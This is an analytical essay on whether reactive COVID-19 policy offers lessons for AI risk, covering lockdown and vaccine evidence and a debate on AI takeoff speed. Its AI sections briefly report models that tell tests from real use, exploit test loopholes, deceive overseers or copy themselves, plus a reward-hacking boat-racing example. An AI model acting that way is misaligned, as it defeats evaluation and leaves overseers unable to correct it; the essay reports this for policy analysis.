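# Whether the lessons of the COVID-19 response apply to AI risk

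## The COVID-19 response and the question it raises about AI

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, which began to spread among people in late 2019 and became a worldwide pandemic in under three months. By 2023 the disease had killed more than 6.7 million people, according to *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023).

Most governments worked out their response to COVID-19 while the disease was spreading. They closed schools and shops, reopened them and closed them again, expanded testing, and began vaccinating about a year after the first reports of the disease. The response was clumsy and very costly, but societies came through and most of ordinary life returned. The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) may behave differently because they may grow as the technology improves. Governments handled the virus by waiting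 for trouble and then correcting course. Whether they could handle AI risks the same way depends on what really happened in the pandemic and how closely AI resembles it.

### From Wuhan to the end of the emergency

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent local hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. The World Health Organization (WHO) knew about the outbreak a day later. The chronology in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states, shows that the news reached WHO by three separate routes. Detection was fast, but understanding how the disease spread took longer. WHO's own timeline (2020) records that on 14 January it passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". Six days later, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that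 the disease was passing between people. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths.

WHO declared an international public health emergency, the strongest alarm it can raise, on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China. On 4 February its Director-General told member states that they had "a window of opportunity". Few used it. The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month", and Heather Hallett, who chairs the United Kingdom's public inquiry into the pandemic, used the same words about her own country. Her *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments had failed to grasp how urgent the threat was. According to the Panel, governments generally failed to act because they did not appreciate the danger or know what to do about it, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences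 remained uncertain.

Confirmed cases worldwide passed 100,000 on 7 March. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The UK announced strict limits on social contact on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March, nearly twelve weeks after WHO first heard of the outbreak. Confirmed cases worldwide passed a million on 4 April.

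The improvising was clear in testing and masks. WHO published a first laboratory protocol for detecting the virus on 13 January, but on 21 March it was still issuing advice for countries that did not have enough tests. In early February the Director-General warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits. WHO's advice also changed. On 4 February its staff thought people without symptoms might shed the virus, and they wanted more detailed studies. On 2 April they reported evidence that such people did infect others, and on 6 April they issued new guidance with a section on mask use by healthy people.

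Vaccines came in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. According to Hallett, the UK was the first country to start a vaccination programme. It went back into lockdown in January 2021 because a more transmissible variant, Alpha, was spreading faster than teams could vaccinate people. Another variant, Omicron, brought some restrictions back in late 2021. The last UK restrictions ended in May 2022. WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023, according to the online reference page *Timeline of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

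### A moderately dangerous virus

Calling the virus "moderately" dangerous refers to the risk that each infection carried, not to the total number of deaths, which ran into the millions. The usual measure of this risk is the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die of the infection. Hospital records miss many infections because many infected people never see a doctor. Researchers therefore test samples of the population for antibodies, estimate from the results how many people have had the virus, and divide the number of deaths by that estimate.

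The largest exercise of this kind for the period before vaccines, *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), covers 190 countries and territories. It puts the median at 0.466 percent in April 2020, or a little under five deaths per thousand infections. An earlier and lower estimate came from Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, with a median of 0.27 percent across 51 locations, though without an adjustment for how old the people in those places were. That matters a great deal, since age changes the risk more than almost anything else:

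| Age | Estimated infection fatality rate before vaccines |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0023% |
| 30 | 0.0573% |
| 60 | 1.0035% |
| 90 | 20.3292% |

These figures come from the same 190-country analysis, and the risk of death rises almost nine-thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. Rickards and Kilpatrick also found a steep rise with age in New York City in the spring of 2020, from 0.06 percent among adults aged 18 to 45 to 4.7 percent among those over 75. Countries with many old people therefore had more deaths per infection. In Portugal, for example, the rate was above 2 percent in July 2020.

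Other diseases have been far deadlier than COVID-19 to the people who caught them. SARS, a related coronavirus that spread in 2003, killed 774 of 8,096 known patients, or nearly 10 percent. Ebola outbreaks have killed around half of known patients on average, with wide variation. The 1918 influenza is commonly said to have killed 2 to 3 percent of those who fell ill, many of them healthy young adults, but nobody could test for the virus at the time, so the true rate is uncertain. These figures all leave out infections that nobody noticed, so they somewhat exaggerate a real gap with COVID-19.

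In the UK's worst-case planning, up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus. That would kill roughly one person in 270 at the median fatality rate of April 2020, and roughly one in 13 at the fatality rate of SARS. Societies could survive a month's delay in responding to a virus with the lower fatality rate. The SARS outbreak didn't test whether they could survive the same delay at the higher rate, because patients became infectious only some days after their symptoms began, which gave health workers time to isolate them.

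The danger per infection also did not rise while governments were learning. The median fatality rate fell by about a third between April 2020 and January 2021, probably because doctors got better at treating the disease. Some of this was luck. Nobody had planned in detail for a variant that could escape immunity, although advisers repeatedly named it as the biggest strategic risk. Hallett judged that the Omicron wave would have been disastrous if that variant had been as severe as the earlier ones.

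### Reacting and preparing

Reactive policy means acting after harm or clear signs of it appear, and then adjusting by trial and error. The first UK lockdown was an almost pure example. All four governments imposed it without having planned for a compulsory lockdown or looked hard at what closing schools would do to children, and they had to work out later how to end it. By 2021 they had learned to plan their way out of lockdown more carefully. But trial and error corrects mistakes only if somebody acts on them, and in the autumn of 2020 the governments repeated many of their mistakes from the spring, despite having much better data and ample warning of a second wave. Hallett calls this "inexcusable".

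Preparedness means plans, stocks, legal powers and trained people that are in place before an emergency. The standard example is East Asia. After SARS, governments in the worst-affected countries set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak and moved health protection into new central agencies. Deakin and Meng (2021), in *Governing catastrophes*, suggest that this experience might explain how quickly South Korea and Taiwan responded in 2020. Their caution is justified, because these countries also differ from Europe in many other ways.

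The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of countries' readiness, but the Independent Panel found that neither this ranking nor the official assessments predicted how well countries would do. East Asia's preparedness was itself a reaction to a smaller disaster, the SARS outbreak seventeen years earlier. Reacting to one disaster can therefore prepare a society for the next, if the first is small enough to learn from and the society has enough time to prepare before the second.

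### Three ways AI could do harm

The discussion of AI risk depends on capability, meaning what an AI system can do, regardless of what people use it for. Capability has been rising fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It found that by the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The best systems have since gone far beyond half an hour.

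The simplest case is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do deliberate harm. A more capable system gives that person more help, and the skills that make it useful are often the same ones that make it harmful. A system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons.

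AI systems can cause harm without anyone intending it when they invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. This risk can grow with capability. A better system makes fewer mistakes at any given task, but people give it more important tasks and watch it less closely. Agents add to the risk because they act on their own, which leaves less time for a person to step in before a mistake does damage.

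Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is the most disputed of the three. The usual worry is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance that somebody can switch off, but one that could plan far ahead, copy itself or deceive its overseers would be harder to stop. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant ways. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. This is a problem for reactive policy because if testing does not reveal a dangerous capability, there may be nothing to react to until after release. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall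 it.

Much then depends on how fast AI advances. A slow takeoff is a path to very powerful AI that takes years and passes through weaker systems that already change the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's measurable definition, quoted in Krakovna (2020), *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, is that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff would provide early failures to learn from, much as SARS came before COVID-19, but a fast one might provide none, and the case for relying on reaction would then be very weak. Krakovna doubted that institutions would make good use of the extra time a slow takeoff would give them.

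### Two claims to test

The case for responding to AI risk reactively rests on two claims, that reactive policy worked well enough against COVID-19 and that whatever made it work is also present for AI. The case fails if either claim is false, so a sound response to COVID-19 could still be the wrong model for AI.

Whether the response went "well enough" depends on the standard. The restrictions and vaccines saved many lives compared with letting the virus run, but the record looks much worse compared with acting sooner. By one estimate, a UK lockdown one week earlier would have meant some 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. For AI, the most useful standard may be whether the mistakes stayed small enough for people to recover from them and try again. The evidence on this first claim comes mainly from studies that estimate the effect of particular measures and from official inquiries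 that establish what ministers knew and when. Comparisons between countries also help, although Deakin and Meng warn that it is hard to attribute differences in outcomes to differences in institutions.

The second claim depends on what made the response work, and the history suggests several conditions. The harm was visible, because sick people filled hospitals and officials could count them. The danger of each infection stayed within a narrow range while governments learned. Keeping people apart slowed the virus even before anyone understood it well. A government that handled the first wave badly had another chance in the second.

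There has been no AI disaster on the scale of the pandemic, so the evidence on whether AI shares these features is indirect. Comparing the two cases can identify differences but not how much they matter. Simple mathematical models can show what happens when a danger grows during the delay between a warning and a response, but their results depend on the growth rates assumed. Surveys and data on behaviour offer some evidence on whether public alarm would come in time to move governments. The most direct evidence is the record of how companies and governments have reacted to AI warnings so far, but those warnings have been small. Emergency plans for AI show what officials and researchers think they would need to have ready, which is evidence only of intentions. The pandemic gave good reason to be careful with such evidence, because in early 2020 British ministers relied in part on assurances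 that the country was properly prepared.

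## Studies of what reactive COVID policy achieved

Estimates of how many deaths Europe's restrictions prevented in the spring of 2020 range from about 6,000 to more than three million. The gap is this wide mainly because the researchers compared the restrictions with different alternatives, not because of bad data. How we judge reactive policy therefore depends a good deal on which alternative is the right comparison.

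### How many deaths the restrictions prevented

Until vaccines arrived, governments relied mostly on non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures other than drugs or vaccines, such as closing schools or limiting gatherings. These measures aim to lower the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

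The figure of three million comes from *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), which covers eleven countries up to 4 May 2020. Most countries were testing only the severely ill, so the researchers worked backwards from deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus some weeks earlier. They also estimated the reproduction number, which their model allowed to change only on days when a government introduced a measure. The estimate fell from about 3.8 to an average of 0.66. When they reran the model with the number held at its starting value, it produced 3.1 million more deaths. A summary from the researchers' own university, NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), gives the UK's share as 470,000.

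In that second run, nobody in Europe reacts to the epidemic. The eleven countries have about 375 million people, so roughly one person in 117 would have died by early May. That could happen only if most of the population caught the virus within a few months. Flaxman and colleagues called this scenario "illustrative only". They accepted that people would have taken precautions without orders, which makes their figure too high, though they also left out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

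Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary under the same title, criticized the model on the grounds that the reproduction number falls anyway as people become immune. Immunity can't explain much of the drop, because only 3 to 4 percent of the population had caught the virus by May. A review by opponents of lockdowns, *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, cites a reanalysis that allowed for differences in how easily people catch the virus and reduced the estimate from 3.1 million to about 132,000. With so much natural protection, the large second waves that followed in many of the same countries would be unlikely.

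The objection about voluntary behaviour is much stronger. If people stayed at home out of fear in the same weeks that governments imposed closures, the model's estimate of what the closures achieved includes the effect of that fear. *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of the modelling, reports that the Belgian state nevertheless used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

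### Which measures mattered

Flaxman and colleagues attributed an 81 percent cut in transmission to lockdowns, but they could not separate lockdowns from the measures that came just before. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, had a better chance of doing so. They covered 41 countries that had introduced different measures in different orders, and they used both cases and deaths. They estimated these effects for January to May 2020:

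| Measure | Cut in the reproduction number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people or fewer | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 or fewer | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 or fewer | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
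| Stay-at-home order, on top of everything else | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The harshest measure added little once the others were in place. A country with a starting reproduction number of 3.3 could probably have brought it below 1 by closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people, but only narrowly, since multiplying the central estimates gives 0.97.

The ranking of the measures has held up better than the exact sizes of their effects. It stayed broadly the same when Brauner and colleagues varied their assumptions in 206 ways. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, which reanalysed their data with a different model, gives smaller effects in a very similar order. But even with this design, researchers can't separate a measure's direct effect from its effect as a signal. For example, closing schools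 may have worked partly because it showed parents that the danger was serious.

### Why a later review found so little

The low estimates come from *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, by the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), which pooled the results of earlier studies. It included only studies that compared how deaths changed in places with stricter and laxer rules. Of 19,646 search results, 32 studies qualified, and 22 of these gave numbers that could be combined. Eight used an index of how strict each government's rules were, and on average they implied that lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 percent, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe. Studies of particular measures implied a reduction of 10.7 percent, or about 23,000 deaths.

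The 3.2 percent measures the average lockdown against a policy of official recommendations, where people hear about the danger and get advice but no orders. It is little help in estimating what would have happened if nobody had reacted. Herby and colleagues accepted that some compulsory measures might have been needed to make people cautious, in which case mild lockdowns may have done almost as much as strict ones.

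The average is also fragile. The eight estimates range from 35 percent fewer deaths to 12 percent more. Herby and colleagues gave more weight to studies with smaller margins of error, so three of the eight carry about three-quarters of the weight. An unweighted average gives 8.9 percent. An earlier version of the review, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19* (2022), put the same effect at 0.2 percent.

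A study with a small margin of error can still be biased. Governments lock down when they expect many deaths, which can make strict policies look unsuccessful. Herby and colleagues replied that governments mostly copied their neighbours, and that no European country had recorded more than one death per million when it locked down. The second point is weak because deaths lag infections by weeks, so a country with few deaths may already have a large epidemic.

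Critics of mandatory restrictions had better arguments for why compulsion might add little. In Germany, 77 percent of the infections that officials traced to outbreaks happened in homes, hospitals and workplaces that the general restrictions didn't cover. People may also take fewer precautions when cases fall, which undoes part of the gain.

Sweden offers a check because it imposed no lockdown in the first wave. Researchers have built a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted mix of other countries whose epidemics at first resembled Sweden's, and compared its deaths with Sweden's actual deaths. Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) used this method in *The lockdown effect* and estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut deaths by about 38 percent. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* puts the reduction at 47 percent by the end of June.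 *The unseen toll*, which counts deaths from all causes, estimates about 30 extra deaths per 100,000 people, or some 3,000 in all. Herby and colleagues excluded such studies because each covers a single country and has only a short period before the lockdown for matching the mix. Those are fair concerns, but the results are still far above 3 percent.

Born and colleagues also found that Swedes had considerably reduced their movements without being ordered to. Whether people stayed home out of fear or under orders matters less for judging reactive policy, since both responses came after the danger was visible. The 2020 essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (X-risks are dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) makes this case. Its author had expected far more uncontrolled spread and concluded that people and governments plan badly but react strongly to danger they can see.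 They became more careful when cases rose and relaxed when cases fell, so the reproduction number hovered around 1 in countries without much of a plan.

The essay also suggests that reactive measures would fail against a sufficiently transmissible virus, and the figures from Brauner and colleagues give the limit. Together, the measures they studied cut transmission by 77 percent, which is enough to shrink an epidemic if the virus's starting reproduction number is below about 4.3, as SARS-CoV-2's happened to be. If the number were 8, the essay's example, the same measures would reduce it only to 1.84 and the epidemic would keep growing.

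### The price of a week

In her Module 2 report of November 2025, Hallett concluded that the UK should have locked down a week earlier. According to the executive summary, modelling had "established" that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The 48 percent came from a model by Knock and colleagues, on which the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave evidence, and the inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself.

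A figure of this size is consistent with simple arithmetic. If infections double every week, acting a week earlier means that about half as many people are infected when the epidemic starts to shrink, and about half as many die in the wave that follows. The harm done by a delay therefore depends on the doubling time.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the inquiry's word "established" overstated the confidence in the figure. It had also learned from Ferguson that the model moved both the compulsory lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In the model, the 23,000 deaths therefore result from a week's delay in the whole response. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive but kept the finding on timing, which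 he said rested on all the evidence.

Other critics rejected the number outright. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reported that the epidemiologists Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" that a week could matter so much when the best review put the whole effect of lockdowns at about 3 percent. But the two figures measure different things, since the 3 percent is what orders added to advice and the 48 percent comes from moving both earlier.

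A more serious challenge is a study in the journal *Health Economics*, also quoted by UnHerd, which found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that had acted earlier. But this comparison is difficult, because the countries the virus reached first had reason to act first and already had more infections when they did. The modelling, in turn, depends largely on the growth rate it assumes. It is fairly certain that acting earlier would have reduced deaths, but 23,000 is only a rough estimate of how many.

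The delay came partly from not knowing how far the virus had spread. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the scientific advisers didn't know this and so didn't recommend a change, according to the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym. Pym also reported the inquiry's finding that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. A day later it was clear that there were several times more cases than the government had estimated.

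Lack of knowledge is a weak excuse for the delays in the UK's response in autumn 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's second national lockdown in November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but these did not begin until 23 October. Northern Ireland's advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but the government imposed only four. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, its cases grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

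Delay also made the eventual response harsher. Hallett stressed that she did not favour lockdowns. She thought the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if ministers had introduced the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner.

### Countries that acted early

Excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal years, are a fairer way to compare countries because they don't depend on how much each country tested. WHO estimated in 2022 that the UK had about 110 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, and Sweden about half that. South Korea's rate was close to zero, and New Zealand had fewer deaths than in normal years. WHO published no figure for Taiwan, which isn't a member, but Taiwan had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020.

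Sweden's figure suggests that the strictness of the rules did not decide everything. But Sweden did much worse than Norway, which locked down and is more similar to Sweden than Britain is.

The successful countries used different methods. New Zealand closed its borders and locked down on 25 March 2020, when it had about 200 cases and no deaths. South Korea and Taiwan avoided national lockdowns and relied on testing, tracing, quarantine and masks. Geography helped all three, since New Zealand and Taiwan are islands and South Korea's only land border is sealed. In all three, most COVID-19 deaths came after Omicron arrived, when most adults had already been vaccinated. Early action had delayed the spread of the virus, and the delay was valuable because a vaccine became available in the meantime.

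Experience of SARS explains only some of this early action. Taiwan fits that explanation well, but South Korea had only three SARS cases in 2003 and changed its laws after an outbreak of MERS, a different coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015. The changes let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency and gave officials more power to trace contacts. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and still acted early. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, with more than 40 deaths, yet lost over 15,000 people to COVID-19 in 2020. A past outbreak seems to help when a government responds to it with laws and working systems, though a handful of countries is too few to prove that.

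### Why vaccines came within a year

Developing a vaccine usually takes ten to twenty years, Hallett notes in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which accompanied her April 2026 report on vaccines and drugs. DSIT's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) told the UK inquiry that no vaccine had ever before curbed an ongoing pandemic.

Much of the work on the vaccines was done before the virus appeared. Researchers had spent decades on mRNA, the genetic material that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use to make the body produce a piece of the virus, and many had hoped to use it against cancer. They had learned from work on MERS how to stabilise the coronavirus spike protein, which became the target of most of the vaccines. The Oxford team could insert a gene from a new pathogen into a carrier virus called ChAdOx1, and had tested a MERS vaccine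 of this type in people in 2018. Sarah Gilbert, who led the design of the Oxford vaccine, was using the carrier against the new virus by 26 January 2020, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Gilbert (2025) says in her own statement that intensive work began several weeks before the UK's first confirmed cases on 30 January.

The response to the pandemic also sped up vaccine development. Governments paid for several candidate vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and regulators sped up their reviews. The epidemic itself helped too, because trials produce results sooner when many people are catching the disease. Without the earlier research, this money and urgency would have achieved much less.

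The benefit of vaccination was very large, but its size is disputed. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) simulated the epidemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. It estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in its first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimated only 2.5 million over nearly four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed lower fatality rates and multiplied them by the number of infections and the protection that vaccines gave. Watson and colleagues also counted the infections that vaccinated people didn't pass on, and their simulation without vaccines had much larger epidemics.

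These methods produce very different estimates, as the British figures illustrate. Hallett cites a study that credits vaccines with saving almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. If so, Britain, with less than 1 percent of the world's people, had nearly a fifth of all the lives saved in the low global estimate. Its old population and early vaccination probably don't fully explain this. Even by the low estimate, vaccines were one of the most successful parts of the response.

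Drugs were a quicker success. A large British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. By March 2021 it had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide.

### What the restrictions cost

The best-measured harm from these policies is lost learning. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries. On average, pupils had lost about 35 percent of what they would normally learn in a school year, and poorer children had lost more. Few had caught up by the time the studies ended. These children were in very little danger from the virus, and the policy that set back their learning mostly protected older people.

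It is harder to say how much of the economic cost was due to restrictions because, as with deaths, the answer depends on what people would have done without them. Britain's output fell by about a tenth in 2020, but people who fear infection stop going to restaurants even without a lockdown. Born and colleagues found that a lockdown would have added little to Sweden's economic losses. Herby and colleagues, however, cite a comparison of 25 European countries in which stricter rules were associated with a sharper fall in growth and no fewer excess deaths.

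Governments mostly didn't weigh these harms beforehand. British prime minister Starmer (2025) told Parliament that the inquiry had found that the official advice lacked proper economic and social modelling. The "Stay at Home" campaign was effective, but its simplicity risked discouraging people from leaving home for medical help.

### The variants as a changing threat

The virus's properties hardly changed for most of 2020. The variants that followed are the pandemic's closest example of a danger that grows while people respond to it.

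Nicholas Davies and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the Alpha variant spread 43 to 90 percent more easily than earlier variants and, in a separate paper, that it raised an infected person's risk of death by about 61 percent. Delta spread more easily still, and Twohig and colleagues (2021) found that people in England who caught it were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital as those with Alpha. Omicron spread fastest of all, partly by infecting people who already had some immunity, but it was milder. Nyberg and colleagues (2022) estimated that the risk of death in England was about 70 percent lower than with Delta. This drop in severity was not guaranteed. Patients usually infect others well before they die, so becoming less deadly does little to help a virus spread.

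Alpha also raised the reproduction number past the limit of 4.3 calculated above. With a starting value of 3.3, an increase of 43 to 90 percent gives 4.7 to 6.3, too high for the spring 2020 measures alone to contain. The British lockdown of January 2021 did bring infections down, but by then many people had some immunity from earlier infection, and vaccination was beginning. Masks and mass testing, which Brauner and colleagues hadn't included, probably helped too.

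Governments got faster, though not steadily. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the threat from Alpha "entirely foreseeable" and found that all four UK governments waited to act until infections were critical. They did better with Delta, delaying planned reopenings so that more people could get vaccinated first. When Omicron appeared, the British government announced new travel and mask rules on 27 November 2021, the day after WHO named the variant. In 2020, it had taken nearly twelve weeks from the first reports to a lockdown. The response lag, the time from the first usable warning to a measure that takes effect, had shrunk a great deal, at least for the first and mildest steps. By then officials had laboratories that could spot a new variant, rules they could bring back, and vaccines. Even so, the inquiry reported over 30,000 British deaths with COVID-19 from November 2021 to June 2022.

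The variants are only a partial test of reacting to a growing danger. Doctors already knew how to detect and treat the disease, and the existing vaccines still protected well against severe illness. The threat grew perhaps two- or threefold, in ways scientists could measure within weeks, while the defences were also growing.

### One virus, no control group

Governments did not impose lockdowns at random, so the effects are hard to isolate. In March 2020 most European countries introduced several measures within a few weeks, while frightened people were changing their habits and the weather was improving. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* that later data have other problems: immunity builds up, variants replace each other, and measures interact. More studies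 of the same months won't remove these difficulties.

The reproduction number fell below 1 in all eleven countries that Flaxman and colleagues studied, and separate studies using hospital and case records found much the same for France and Germany. Voluntary changes in behavior and government measures together clearly stopped the first wave well before immunity could have. How much of this was due to compulsion remains uncertain, and a reader who trusts only one type of study will be too confident either way.

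A more serious limit for AI is that all these countries faced the same virus at about the same time. Comparing them can show which responses worked better against COVID-19, but not how any of them would have coped with a danger ten times greater. Only the variants offer any evidence on that, and how dangerous they were varied only within a narrow range.

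## Arguments from comparison: what is alike and what differs

In 2020, people who had worried about AI for years watched governments respond to a pandemic, another danger that experts had long predicted. Some concluded that the world would bungle AI in much the same way. Others were surprised by how hard people fought the virus once they were frightened.

### Experience, warnings and consensus

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, started the debate with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She thought institutions had the same opportunities during COVID-19 as they would in a slow takeoff to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree early that the problem was serious, but that most had wasted them.

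The lessons of SARS applied poorly to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Most Western countries then wasted the weeks of warning from China. This troubled Krakovna because buying protective equipment and expanding testing would have been cheap, and the risk was familiar. She expected governments to do worse with a danger as hard to picture as advanced AI. Agreement that the virus was serious also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling it "overblown", so anyone who acted in time risked looking foolish. She saw the same pattern in AI, where sceptics seemed prudent and people who wanted early action seemed to be panicking.

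In a later review of the essay Krakovna stood by the comparison and added examples. Britain put off restrictions against the Alpha variant partly because ministers didn't want to "cancel Christmas". Britain and Canada answered Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading at home. She also noted that the virus might have escaped from a laboratory, yet this possibility had led to no serious new effort to ban experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. (The United States ordered a halt to federal funding for such work in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak.)

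Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), agreed that governments had done badly but doubted that this was much evidence about AI. He estimated that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be fast enough if a slow takeoff left several years for the important decisions. He added that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments decide quickly.

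That qualification greatly weakens his argument. Governments acted in March 2020 because hospitals were filling up. Their record before 2020 is a better guide to how they behave without a crisis, and it is poor. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, reports in *Lessons from COVID-19* that pandemic exercises in various countries had revealed large gaps in preparation, and that governments often left them unfilled.

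Shah also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems become more powerful, even though the effects would get worse. Researchers could then find the causes in weak systems and fix them before anyone built a dangerous one. He thought COVID-19 had been harder in this respect because it brought new problems, such as a worldwide mask shortage that no country could solve by importing more. Raymond Arnold, another participant, found it odd to expect fewer surprises from an unprecedented technology than from a virus. He also pointed out that many of the failures of 2020 involved problems people already understood. Shah conceded this second point and amended his comment to say that novelty didn't explain the failure. He kept his argument about time and another about prevention.

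The disagreement about surprises depends on what counts as having met a problem before. Shah's example was an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. A narrow lesson from this applies only to one level of one game, while the broadest possible lesson is that AI systems sometimes do things people don't want, and anyone who had solved that problem would have solved alignment. Shah said he didn't know how to decide which description was right. The same difficulty arises with SARS, where the lesson of isolating people with symptoms was too narrow for COVID-19, but the lesson of testing and tracing quickly was not.

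### Was the pandemic slow or fast?

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI's future, thought COVID-19 looked more like a fast takeoff than the slow one Krakovna had compared it to, because the virus was irrelevant until early 2020 and then suddenly everywhere. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would be doing a large share of the world's work before it became dangerous, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. The effects of COVID-19 were harder to see. It took months of careful data analysis to show that it was worse than seasonal flu, and it mostly killed old people, whose deaths cause less alarm.

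Another participant replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all been warnings in the previous two decades. Krakovna then improved on her original essay by suggesting that the response from January 2020 onwards is most relevant to an AI takeoff lasting months, while the state of readiness before 2020 is most relevant to a slow takeoff. The dismal part of the COVID record therefore applies to the slow takeoff, which is supposed to be safer, and the impressive part applies to the faster, more frightening one.

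She also doubted that seeing AI in use would show people its dangers. Someone whose household robot has never tried to take over the world might take that as proof that the worries are exaggerated. This seems right, and it weakens Barnett's comparison with cars, because a car's dangers are as easy to see as its uses.

Barnett (2023) later made a broader case for optimism in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He argued against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise in many stories of AI disaster that society will barely react. AI was still fairly harmless in 2023, yet it had already prompted an international summit, hearings in the US Congress and an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakens that piece of evidence. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States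 would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. His main worry was that governments would regulate hastily and badly.

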